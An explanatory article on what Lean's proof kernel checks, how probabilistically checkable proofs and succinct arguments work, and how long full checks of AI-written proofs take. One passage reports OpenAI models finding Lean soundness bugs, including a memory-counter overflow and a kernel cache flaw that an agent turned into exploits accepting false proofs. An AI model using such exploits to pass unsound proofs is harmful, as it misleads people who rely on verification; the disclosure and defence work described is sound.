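# What probabilistic spot-checking adds when a proof kernel can check proofs in full

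## What does a proof kernel check, and what does it leave to the reader?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. One of the earliest, Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, dates from 1967. Coq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean are among the best known today. Many proof assistants contain a proof kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs.

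People used to write nearly all of these proofs by hand, but AI systems now write many of them, including proofs of new research results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two such proofs from August and September 2026, one from Anthropic on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one from OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Both were formalized in Lean within hours or days.

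Theoretical computer science offers a different way to become convinced that a long proof is correct. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is encoded so that a reader who looks at a few random places will very probably catch any false claim. A succinct argument is a short certificate that a long computation gave a stated result. Both rely on spot-checks, which test only a small random part of the evidence. What they could add when a kernel can check the whole proof depends on exactly what the kernel does.

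### From a statement to a proof term

In his slide deck *Lean*, de Moura, the founder of the Lean proof assistant, uses the theorem that 3 is odd, which is small enough to follow in full detail.

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines `odd n` to mean "there is a k with n = 2k + 1", where `Nat` is the type of natural numbers and `Prop` is the type of propositions. In the second line, `odd 3` is the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. The proof script comes after `:=`. It gives 1 as the value of k and uses `decide` to prove the equation 3 = 2·1 + 1. `decide` is a tactic, a procedure that fills in a chain of formal inferences so that the author doesn't have to write them out.

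Scripts leave a great deal open. Nothing in this one fixes which operation `+` stands for (Lean uses the same sign for integers, vectors and much else), or that the angle brackets build a proof of existence. Elaboration is the work of settling all this. De Moura, Avigad and colleagues (2015), in *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory*, define it as the passage from a partially specified expression to a completely precise one. For `odd 3` the outcome is roughly the following, leaving out the arguments that Lean normally hides when it prints a term:

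```
Exists.intro 1 (of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true))
```

This is the proof term, the full proof. Lean's logic handles a proposition as a kind of data type and a proof of it as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then the same sort of job as checking that an expression denotes a vector, as Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*. The kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the formal statement:

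1. `Eq.refl true` proves `true = true`.
2. `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof that a decision procedure returns `true` on some proposition into a proof of that proposition. The proposition here is 3 = 2·1 + 1. The kernel runs the procedure, gets `true`, and so the proof of `true = true` fits.
3. `Exists.intro` takes a number, together with a proof that the number has some property, and gives a proof that such a number exists. The whole term therefore proves "there is a k with 3 = 2k + 1".
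4. The kernel unfolds the definition of `odd 3`, arrives at the same proposition, and accepts.

Put 2 in place of 1 and the equation becomes 3 = 5. The decision procedure returns `false`, `true = true` no longer fits, and the kernel rejects the term. (In ordinary use the kernel never sees this bad term, because `decide` evaluates the same equation and fails first. The kernel's check matters when somebody builds the term by other means.)

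Longer proofs work the same way, but each word of script stands for far more text. In a proof by Avigad and colleagues that two eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are linearly independent, one call to the tactic `simp` expands into five separate rewriting steps. The underlying language is still tiny. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) specifies Lean's logic using six kinds of expression: variables, universes (the types of types), references to named constants, function application, function definition and "for all".

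### Why nobody has to trust the search

An algorithm can decide whether a given object is a proof of a given statement, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk build on this difference in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. They say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. This program is short enough for a logician to read, even when the proof runs to many megabytes.

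Lean meets the criterion by making every tactic produce a term that the kernel checks. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. The same reasoning applies when a language model produces the term, because the kernel checks it the same way whether the model found it through an elegant idea or after a million failed attempts.

Some proof assistants get a small trusted core from a different design, the LCF architecture. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares it with de Bruijn's approach. In the LCF architecture, a theorem is a value of a protected type in a programming language, and only a few trusted functions can create such values. These systems often discard the proof steps after checking them. Barendregt and Wiedijk call such proofs ephemeral and stored ones petrified. One party can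 give a petrified proof to another, so it is the natural starting point for any scheme meant to convince someone else.

In the toy example, the kernel ran a calculation as well as reading steps. Because of such calculations, even a short term can take a lot of work to check. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, gives the example of ack(100) − ack(100) = 0, where ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Proving this by computing both sides is hopeless, but it is trivial to prove first that n − n = 0 for every n and then apply that result to ack(100).

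### What remains to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for people to believe an accepted proof. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the engineering aim as concentrating trust in a small amount of code and rules, since nobody can eliminate the need for it. For Lean, the base starts with the logic, which must be consistent, and the kernel, which must implement that logic correctly.

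The reader also has to decide whether to accept the axioms a proof uses. Lean has three standard ones: logically equivalent propositions are equal, one may choose an element from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal when one forms a quotient. An author can add others. An unfinished proof also depends on an axiom, because Lean translates the placeholder `sorry` into `sorryAx`. Some proofs run compiled code and assert the result as an axiom, so the reader must trust Lean's compiler too.

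For a definition, the kernel checks only that it is well formed. It can't check that the definition of `odd` matches the English word. If the author had defined `odd n` as `n = 2 * k` for some `k`, the kernel would accept a proof of `odd 4`.

A kernel also depends on the compiler that built it, the operating system and the hardware. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in these would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would agree on the same mistake; he worried more about bugs in the checking program itself. That view is sensible for accidental faults, but it seems too relaxed when somebody is searching for faults on purpose. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes to a September release, lists three routes to a proof of `False`, a proposition from which every other follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using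 the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The third, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, forced a 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime to wrap around and used the resulting corruption to get a proof accepted. Each route needed a deliberately constructed input, and the release closes all three. It also stops Lean from building against older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases.

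### Exported proofs and independent kernels

The usual defence against a faulty kernel is to check the proof again with a second kernel written by someone else. An exporter writes the definitions, axioms and proof terms to a file in the kernel's own language. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing external checkers, the external program then parses the file, checks the declarations against Lean's rules, and tests whether the type of each theorem's proof term agrees with the theorem's statement. Finally, it prints the statements the user asks for. Nobody has to trust the exporter, because the user relies on what the external checker accepted and printed. Export is also the only way to avoid trusting the parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the parser and the elaborator.

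Lean now ships with five kernels, including the Rust program nanoda and Carneiro's Lean4Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, lists more, including one in x86-64 assembly. The September bugs were a fair test of how much this independence helps, and running nanoda as a second check would have protected a user from two of the three bugs. In one kernel bug, a cache made the answer to an equality query depend on earlier queries. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from it, and nanoda caught both. The memory exploit could not affect nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime. But nanoda also contained the other kernel bug and accepted the bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have that bug.

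The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, using a tool called Comparator. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. A trusted person first writes a challenge file with the formal statement and no proof. Comparator then builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, exports it, and checks it with the chosen kernels. It also confirms that the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that Comparator and its sandbox work, that no single bug defeats all the kernels, and that the person who wrote the challenge made no mistake.

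### Four questions about a machine-written theorem

Readers may take "the proof has been checked" to mean more than it does, so it helps to separate the things they might want to know.

On its own, a proof kernel establishes only that the proof is valid, meaning that the proof term has the type given by the formal statement, under the definitions and axioms in the file. If the trusted base is sound, checking validity requires no human judgement.

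A kernel checks a proof that uses an invented axiom the same way it checks any other proof, so a person has to decide which axioms are acceptable. Software can list the axioms a proof uses, and Comparator can enforce a list of permitted axioms fixed in advance. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, notes that Lean users disagreed about whether the command that prints a theorem's axioms belongs to the trusted base.

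Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means what people intended. Pollack separated "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "What theorem is it?", which a machine cannot answer because that requires comparing the formal statement with an informal idea. The reader must check the statement, any outstanding assumptions and every definition the statement depends on. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which the reader can skip. The reader can still make mistakes. Rute shows a one-line change that makes `+` mean multiplication, after which Lean accepts 1 + 0 = 0 and prints it in exactly that form.

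Barendregt and Wiedijk observed that a person can finish a formal proof before fully understanding it. They were thinking of someone who had at least typed the proof script, but when a model writes the script, there may be no such person. Pollack holds that an explanation does not affect whether a proof is correct, although it may matter a great deal for seeing that the formal theorem expresses the informal one.

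### Why sample what a machine can read in full?

A kernel's check of validity is hard to improve on. The kernel checks every step, so it has no sampling error. Any remaining error comes from the trusted base, and a spot-check doesn't fix that. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a certificate that "this kernel accepts this file" would be correct but worthless as evidence that the proof is valid. The certificate also adds more code to trust and a soundness error, which is the greatest probability that a false claim is accepted. Anyone with the file and enough computing time can also run a different kernel, such as nanoda, instead of relying on a certificate for it.

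Like the kernel, spot-checking leaves the reader to judge the axioms, check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and understand the proof. It could offer only two benefits, less computation and secrecy. A verifier without the computing power to run the kernel on the whole proof might still be able to run a spot-check. Some certificates are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a prover (the party producing the evidence) could convince others of a theorem while keeping the proof private.

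In 1997, Pollack called probabilistic proof a red herring. He argued that someone who tosses the coins personally may believe the outcome, but a written record of the tosses convinces nobody, since the author may have faked them. One ends up believing the testing procedure rather than the proof. This indirectness counts less against probabilistic proof than it seems to, because, as Pollack says, belief through a proof checker is indirect in the same way.

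His other objection is harder to answer. He rejected a proposal to certify cryptographically that some tool had checked a theorem, because he held that a proof checker may accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it. That seems right for anyone able to run a kernel. But a person who lacks the computing power, or is not allowed to see the file, cannot follow Pollack's rule and has to take the word of someone who ran the check. For such a person, a succinct argument has to be better evidence than the word of whoever ran the check.

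## How can a verifier accept a long proof after reading a few bits?

Suppose a formal proof has 112 million lines and exactly one is wrong. A verifier, the party who decides whether to accept the proof, has time to read 10,000 lines and picks them at random. The chance of finding the error is 10,000 in 112 million, or about one in 11,000. To have an even chance, the verifier would have to read 56 million lines, and a verifier with time for that could probably read the whole proof.

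Inspecting a small random sample helps only if faults are fairly frequent, as Walfish and Blumberg point out about auditing rented computers in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. But a purported proof of a false theorem needs only one bad step. The old "proofs" that 1 = 2, which Sudan (2009) cites in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, hide a single error among sound steps.

Making each step easy to inspect doesn't help by itself. Computer scientists can translate the question "does this statement have a proof of at most N symbols?" into a long list of constraints, each involving only three bits, that can all be satisfied together only if such a proof exists. A verifier can then test a random constraint by reading three bits. But, as Sudan points out, some lists that can't be satisfied have an assignment of bits that breaks only one constraint. With n constraints, the test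 may then catch a false claim only about once in n tries.

The verifier also can't rely on copies of a bad line spread through the proof to make it easy to find, because the forger writes the proof and can leave the copies out, as Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* explains. The verifier needs a format in which every attempted proof of a false statement has errors in many places, however cleverly the forger designs it.

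### One false step, spread by a polynomial

Polynomials provide such a format. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. Changing one value in a table therefore changes the polynomial through the table's values almost everywhere. Many error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, rely on the same fact.

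The prover runs a proof checker on the formal proof and records all the intermediate values in a table, called a transcript. Each entry must follow from others by fixed rules. If the checker would reject the proof, any table that ends in "accept" must break at least one rule.

The next step, arithmetization, turns the rules into equations. Walfish and Blumberg show how this works for logic gates, the smallest parts of a computation. Let z₁ and z₂ be the input bits of a gate and z₃ its output. An AND gate has worked correctly if and only if z₃ − z₁z₂ = 0, and an OR gate if and only if z₃ − z₁ − z₂ + z₁z₂ = 0. Since a circuit of gates can carry out any computation of bounded length, such equations can express all the rules of a checker.

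A tiny computation is enough to show the rest. Start with 1 and double it three times. The correct transcript is 1, 2, 4, 8. All arithmetic is in the finite field of the integers from 0 to 100, where one keeps only the remainder after division by 101. (Because 101 is prime, division works as well.)

Let A(x) be the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes the transcript's values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every doubling is correct if A(x+1) − 2A(x) is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. A polynomial with those three roots is a multiple of x(x−1)(x−2), so the whole transcript obeys the rule exactly when some constant q satisfies

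```
A(x+1) − 2A(x) = q · x(x−1)(x−2)     for every x in the field.
```

For the correct transcript, q = 84 works, which is −1/6 in this field.

Suppose a forger claims that the result is 10 and offers the transcript 1, 2, 5, 10. Only the middle doubling is wrong. These values lie on the polynomial A(x) = x² + 1, and the left side of the identity becomes x(2−x). This is zero at x = 0 and x = 2, as it should be, but it equals 1 at x = 1, where the false step is, so no choice of q can make the identity hold.

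The verifier picks a random r among the 101 elements, looks up A(r) and A(r+1), and compares the two sides. If r is 50 and the forger has supplied q = 84, the left side is 24 and the right side is 95, so the verifier rejects. The two sides agree only when r is 0, 2 or 7, so the verifier rejects at the other 98 values, even though only one of the three steps is false. No other choice of q or false transcript gives the forger more than three values where the sides agree, because the difference between the two sides is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3.

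The general fact behind this test is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which also covers polynomials in several variables. Prunescu (2026), in *Proof verification by polynomial fingerprinting*, states it as follows. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a finite field F, and choose r₁, …, rₙ from F independently and at random. Then

```
Pr[ f(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0 ] ≤ d / |F|,
```

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. With one variable, this is just the limit on the number of roots. The usual proof for more variables is an induction. One writes f as a polynomial in the first variable, whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. The leading coefficient is rarely zero at a random point, and when it isn't, only a few values of the first variable make f zero.

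The bound improves quickly as the field grows. A transcript with 112 million entries gives an identity of degree roughly 112 million. Over a field with 2⁶⁴ elements, a false step escapes one random test with probability at most about 6 in a trillion. (The verifier need not multiply out millions of factors like those in x(x−1)(x−2). Practical schemes place the table at points for which the product collapses to a short formula such as xⁿ − 1.)

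Prunescu applies the lemma directly to formal proofs. He gives each formula a 2×2 matrix of polynomials, chosen so that the usual proof steps become matrix operations. A checker replaces the variables with random field elements, computes a numerical fingerprint for each line from those of earlier lines, and compares the last fingerprint with that of the claimed conclusion. The method is meant to speed up individual steps, especially substitutions. The checker still goes through every line, so this is not yet a spot-check. To skip lines, the verifier has to leave that work to the prover and then test the result.

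### How many tests are enough?

If one test catches a false claim with probability δ, k independent tests all miss it with probability (1−δ)ᵏ, which is the soundness error.

| Chance that one test catches a false claim (δ) | Soundness error after 10 tests | Tests needed to get below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 112 million (one random line) | 0.9999999 | about 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 1,375 |
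| 1 in 2 | 0.001 | 20 |
| 98 in 101 (the doubling example) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 |

A verifier that checked random lines would need more than ten times as many tests as the proof has lines. When δ is a constant such as one half, the number of tests depends only on the certainty required, not on the length of the proof.

The formula assumes that the evidence stays fixed while the verifier tests it, and that the prover can't predict the tests. A prover who knew which positions would be tested could put good values there and nonsense everywhere else.

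### Making sure the table holds a polynomial

In the doubling example, the verifier looked up A(r) and A(r+1) and assumed without checking that both came from a polynomial of degree at most 3. A forger could fill the table with other numbers. Walfish and Blumberg describe the crudest version of this trick, in which the prover is supposed to send the values of a polynomial that should be zero everywhere and just sends a string of zeroes.

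The verifier therefore also runs a low-degree test. In the version that Arora describes, the table holds a function of several variables. The verifier picks a random straight line through the space of inputs, reads the table at d+1 points on the line, finds the one-variable polynomial of degree d that fits them, and checks that it matches the table at another random point on the line. A polynomial of degree d always passes. In a variant where the prover supplies the polynomial for each line in a second table, the verifier rejects with probability at least 0.1 or half the fraction of entries in the first table that would have to change to make it a polynomial of degree d, whichever is smaller.

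This test can't detect a few isolated bad entries, so the verifier doesn't directly read the entry it needs. Instead, it reads other entries along a random line through that point and reconstructs the value from them. Each of those entries is in a random place, so most of them are correct. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) shows that this works even when 15% of the table is wrong.

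The verifier must also check that the rules hold everywhere in the table. One way is to show that the violations add up to zero. Over ordinary numbers, Babai and colleagues add the squares of all the violations, since a sum of squares is zero only if every term is. In a finite field, squares can cancel (10² + 1² = 101, which is zero in the example's field), so the verifier instead multiplies the violations by powers of a random number before adding them.

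Adding up 112 million terms would defeat the purpose, but the sumcheck protocol lets the prover do the addition. Arrange the terms as the values of a polynomial p in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1. The prover claims that the total is v. The two parties then proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up p over all the variables except the first, and sends the result as a polynomial q(X) in that variable alone.
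2. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = v, and that the degree of q is not too high.
3. The verifier sends a random field element r₁. The prover must now show that, with the first variable set to r₁, the remaining sum is q(r₁).
4. They repeat this for the other variables. At the end, the verifier needs the value of p at only one random point.

Twenty-seven variables are enough for 134 million terms, so 27 rounds replace more than a hundred million additions. If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round to pass step 2. The next round's total is then also false, unless the random element is one of the few points where the false and true polynomials agree.

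Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved in Isabelle that the protocol's soundness error is at most n·deg(p)/|F|. Isabelle's kernel checked the proof of this spot-checking bound in full. For 27 variables, degree 54 and a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, this bound is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### From transparent proofs to the PCP theorem

Babai and colleagues applied these tools to formal proofs. They had in mind proofs too large for one person to check, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up an estimated 15,000 pages. They proved that a computer can convert every formal proof into a "transparent" one. For any ε > 0, converting a proof of length N takes time N^(1+ε), and a randomized verifier can check the result in time (log N)^O(1/ε). A smaller ε gives a shorter transparent proof but a slower check.

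The construction starts with the history of a machine that checks the original proof. This history can contain faulty steps, or reads that return a value the machine never stored. The verification therefore compares two copies of the history, one ordered by time and one ordered by when the machine last used each piece of memory, which puts contradictory records next to each other. The construction then encodes the history as a polynomial, much as in the doubling example. The transparent proof consists of a table of that polynomial's values and tables of partial sums for the sumcheck, all encoded with an error-correcting code.

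Only the verifier has to be reliable, not the software and hardware that produce the transparent proof. The verifier is tiny, and the same one works for every problem, so people can examine it carefully.

The theorem requires the formal statement, like the proof, to be in an error-correcting code. A verifier that reads only a few bits of ordinary text will probably miss a changed sign, and could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Babai and colleagues considered this requirement a practical matter because formal statements can be long. A self-contained statement in topology, for example, would have to include large amounts of textbook material.

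Two further papers took the number of bits that the verifier reads down to a constant. Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, got it below the logarithm of the input length. Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, then proved what people now call the PCP theorem. It covers every claim for which an ordinary computer can check a proof in polynomial time (the class NP). For each such claim there is a format and a verifier with these properties:

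- The verifier uses a number of random bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the claim, and reads a constant number of bits of the proof.
- If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

One idea behind the constant number of bits is to use a second verifier. Once the first verifier has chosen which bits to look at, its decision is a small computation on those bits. The second verifier can spot-check that computation, so neither has to read all of those bits. If the two verifiers would read q₁(n) and q₂(n) bits on their own, the combined verifier reads about q₂(q₁(n)).

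Irit Dinur later found a proof that starts from naive sampling. It turns the claim into a list of m constraints. A forger may have to break only one of them, so a random test catches the forgery with probability about 1/m. A transformation then doubles that probability while increasing the size of the list by only a constant factor. According to Sudan, about log m rounds raise the probability to a fixed constant. For 112 million constraints, 27 doublings are enough.

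Johan Håstad showed that reading three bits per test catches a false claim with probability close to one half, if the verifier is allowed a tiny chance of rejecting a correct proof. Arora puts the soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after 300 bits.

Early constructions produced proofs too long to be practical. Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* presents a construction whose verifier reads 16 bits, but whose proof length grows slightly faster than n³. The cube of 112 million is about 1.4 × 10²⁴, far more than anyone could store. Later constructions need only n times a power of log n, though their verifiers read more bits. Arora and Safra suspected that the application to formal proofs was "largely of theoretical (as opposed to practical) interest", and they were right about the formats they knew.

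The theorem, as usually applied to formal proofs, assumes that checking time is polynomial in the length of the proof. Lean's kernel also runs calculations, so a short proof term can take more than polynomial time to check. The remedy is to encode the kernel's run instead of the proof term. The relevant length is then the number of steps the kernel takes, which may be much larger than the length of the file.

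### Turning the encoded proof into a certificate

A PCP in its pure form is awkward to use. The verifier can't download the encoded proof, which is longer than the original. Asking the prover for single entries is unsafe, because a dishonest prover could invent each answer after seeing the question.

Joe Kilian outlined a solution in 1992. Before asking anything, the verifier makes the prover commit to the whole encoded proof. The standard tool is a Merkle tree, built from a hash function that turns any data into a short string. The prover hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The prover sends the root to the verifier, who only then chooses random positions. For each position, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the path. With 2³⁰ entries (about a billion)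 and 32-byte hashes, each answer comes with 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

This only works if the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs always exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one and open the same position in two ways. Cryptographers therefore call the result an argument and reserve "proof" for systems that are sound against every prover.

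Kilian's method still requires the prover and verifier to interact, and a record of their exchange convinces nobody else. Pollack made the same complaint about written records of coin tosses. The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in the 1980s, solves this problem by letting neither party choose the coins. The prover computes the "random" positions by hashing the statement and the root of the tree. Anyone can repeat that calculation later, and the prover cannot change the encoded proof without changing the root and therefore the positions.

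Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, used a random function in this way to make short certificates without interaction. He first proved the system secure with a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives a fresh random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Real hash functions are fixed, public programs, so for them he relied on a conjecture that a suitable cryptographic function can replace the oracle.

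Removing the conversation also means the soundness error must be much smaller. In a live exchange, an error of one in a million is safe, because the forger gets one attempt and the verifier notices a failure. With Fiat–Shamir, the forger can work in private, altering an irrelevant entry and recomputing the positions until the positions miss the faults. A million attempts would produce about one success on average. Designers therefore aim for an error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A forger making a trillion attempts per second for a year would then have about a 1 in 40 billion chance of success.

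A succinct argument that needs no interaction is called a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Some SNARKs use hash trees. In another design that Walfish and Blumberg describe, somebody encrypts the verifier's questions once and publishes them, and provers answer without learning which positions the questions concern. The questions can be reused, but everyone has to trust whoever generated them. Without relying on cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed interactive proofs in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Their protocol still requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages, and it suits only certain kinds of circuit.

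### Using an ordinary program as the checker

Early systems translated each program into its own set of equations, which would be laborious and error-prone for a whole proof kernel. TinyRAM, a research system from 2013, instead uses equations that describe a simple processor, with one copy for each step of the run. These equations cover whatever program the processor executes, so a programmer can write ordinary C and compile it.

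A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, develops this idea. It runs an ordinary program and produces a succinct argument that it ran correctly. To apply one to a formal proof, the prover would:

1. compile a proof kernel into the virtual machine's instructions;
2. run it on the exported proof, recording the processor's state at every step and each use of memory;
3. encode this record as polynomials and commit to them;
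4. derive the test positions by hashing, and publish the answers as the certificate.

The certificate establishes that a particular program returned "accept" on a particular input. The verifier identifies both by short hashes, so it must know that the program's hash is the kernel's. Several groups have applied this method to proof checkers.

Existing zkVMs are slow, which Prunescu blames on the equations covering everything the processor does, including the steps in which it merely moves data around. Despite the "zero-knowledge" in their name, a certificate may be short and sound and still reveal something about the proof, so anyone who needs secrecy has to make sure that the system provides it.

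### What each party still has to do

Someone who relies on a SNARK accepts assumptions that a kernel's user does not need. Neither a kernel's check nor the PCP theorem requires a limit on the prover's computing power, but a SNARK's use of a hash function does. Forging a certificate has to take more computation than the prover can do, and the hash function has to behave enough like a random oracle. The implementation also has to be correct, since leaving a single value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash can make forgery possible.

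The verifier must still read the formal statement. Arora and Safra note that reading the input takes time proportional to its length, however little of the proof the verifier looks at. The error-correcting code of 1991 avoids this only for someone who already has the statement in encoded form. A hash of the statement lets a computer confirm that the certificate concerns a certain file, but a person still has to read that file to judge statement fidelity.

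The method saves the prover no work. The conversion starts from a complete formal proof, and Arora cautions that a proof in English won't do. The conversion can't fill a gap in an argument or find a missing lemma, so if an AI system has produced only a sketch, or a script that fails during elaboration, there is no accepting run to encode. Even with a complete proof, the prover has to run the checker on all of it to obtain the transcript, and then encode the transcript. The prover therefore spends at least as long as a full check takes, which is the time the verifier could save.

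## How long does a full check of an AI-written proof take?

Lean's official kernel takes about 11 minutes to check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in full, and the fastest alternative takes about 16 seconds. Both times come from the Lean Kernel Arena in late November 2026, partway through a round of tests.

### How the Arena measures checking time

The Arena runs checkers on exported proofs. It had five in February, according to *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a discussion thread about the site. By late November it had 36, counting variants of the same program. Some are there mostly for fun, such as the kernels written in COBOL and TeX, and one runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine.

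Each checker runs on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases on which checkers may reasonably differ. The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs a checker accepts, then on how many valid ones it rejects, and last on speed.

To compare speeds across different hardware, the Arena counts the processor instructions that a checker executes and converts the count to time at 6 billion instructions per second. The stated time is for a single hypothetical processor core, so spreading the work over several cores doesn't reduce it. A slow laptop would take longer.

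The largest test is Mathlib, the community library of mathematics on which most Lean projects build. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists its export at 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines, the same length as the proof in the sampling example above. Exports are this long because every part of every expression gets its own line. In Breitner's thread, James Hanson gives the example of a theorem about addition that has a one-word proof, `rfl`, but exports to 572 lines, including the definitions it depends on.

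The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, executing about 12 trillion instructions. nanoda takes 16.0 minutes. In January, users in the thread asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel, and nanoda's author suggested that it can use leaner data structures because it only has to do one job. Newer checkers are now much faster than both. The fastest, nano-lean, finishes in 63 seconds, and three others take less than 90.

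### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Arena's test "navier-stokes-euler" is almost certainly OpenAI's formalization. Its name matches the company's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which contains Lean proofs that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations and the related Euler equations can break down.

The project builds on Mathlib, but its 1.5 GB export is about a quarter the size of Mathlib's, so it must leave out most of Mathlib. It must still include the parts that the proof uses, because a kernel can't check a term that refers to missing definitions. The checking time therefore covers everything from the axioms up to the final theorems.

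The official kernel takes 11.2 minutes to check the proof and uses 2.5 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. nano-lean is 41 times faster. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept the proof. Eight others decline it or run out of time, including kiota, which stops without a result after about seven minutes although it can check all of Mathlib.

The remaining checker, Lean4Lean, rejects the proof, but a mismatch in Lean versions is a likelier cause than a bad step. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that Lean4Lean compares some of Lean's basic definitions with the ones it expects, so it is sensitive to the version of Lean. OpenAI's project uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, while the Mathlib test, which Lean4Lean accepts, uses 4.36.0. Lean4Lean also rejects six other valid tests.

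Producing the proof took much longer than checking it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found the argument about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours on "Lean formalization and verification". Those 17 hours are about 90 times the official kernel's checking time and 3,700 times nano-lean's. The true gap in computing effort is probably larger, since the checking times are for a single core and a company can run many copies of a model at once. (Some of the 17 hours also went on verification, but OpenAI gives only the total.)

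The Arena has no tests for three other AI results from late 2026: the local smoothing conjecture about waves, the separation of the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP, and the exotic four-dimensional spheres. The best comparison is an older theorem with a much larger proof.

### Building a project takes longer than checking it

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* calls it the largest Lean proof ever constructed. The proof has about 13 million lines of source code, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives Claude's figure of 5 hours 52 minutes for a clean build on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. If all the cores were busy throughout, that is 563 hours of work for a single core.

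The kernel probably accounts for very little of that time, because a build also includes elaboration. According to slides from Lean (2024), the kernel takes about 4% of Mathlib's build time, while 45% goes to typeclass inference, which determines, for example, which kind of addition a `+` stands for. Most of the rest is tactics and other elaboration.

Since nobody has to trust elaboration, a verifier can skip it and run only a kernel on the exported file. But Comparator starts from the source code, so it requires a build. For a project like OpenAI's, users can shorten the build by downloading a compiled copy of Mathlib, as the repository's instructions suggest.

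Anthropic ran full checks of the Fermat proof. Comparator replayed all of it through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, with small changes to make it faster, accepted every declaration. A commenter on Hacker News said the verification took 15 hours and 230 GB of memory, but gave no source.

That figure is believable. If the official kernel's Mathlib run grew from 9.9 GB of memory to 230 GB, it would take about 13 hours. The kernel's 4% share of 563 core-hours gives about 23 hours. Both estimates are rough, because the first assumes that time and memory grow together, and the second applies a figure for human-written code from 2024 to code that Claude wrote two years later.

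The length of the source suggests a much shorter time, about three hours for a project five or six times the size of Mathlib. But source length is a poor guide because one tactic call can expand into an enormous proof term. About 11,700 of the project's files also set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, in some cases 2,000 times the default, which suggests that many of its lines need a lot of computation. The best guess for the official kernel seems to be 10 to 25 hours. The same check would take 15 to 50 minutes at nano-lean's speed on the Arena's large tests.

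Part of that time is avoidable. Claude's agents proved each theorem in isolation, and about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Removing the copies would make the proof quicker to check, but its validity can be checked without removing them.

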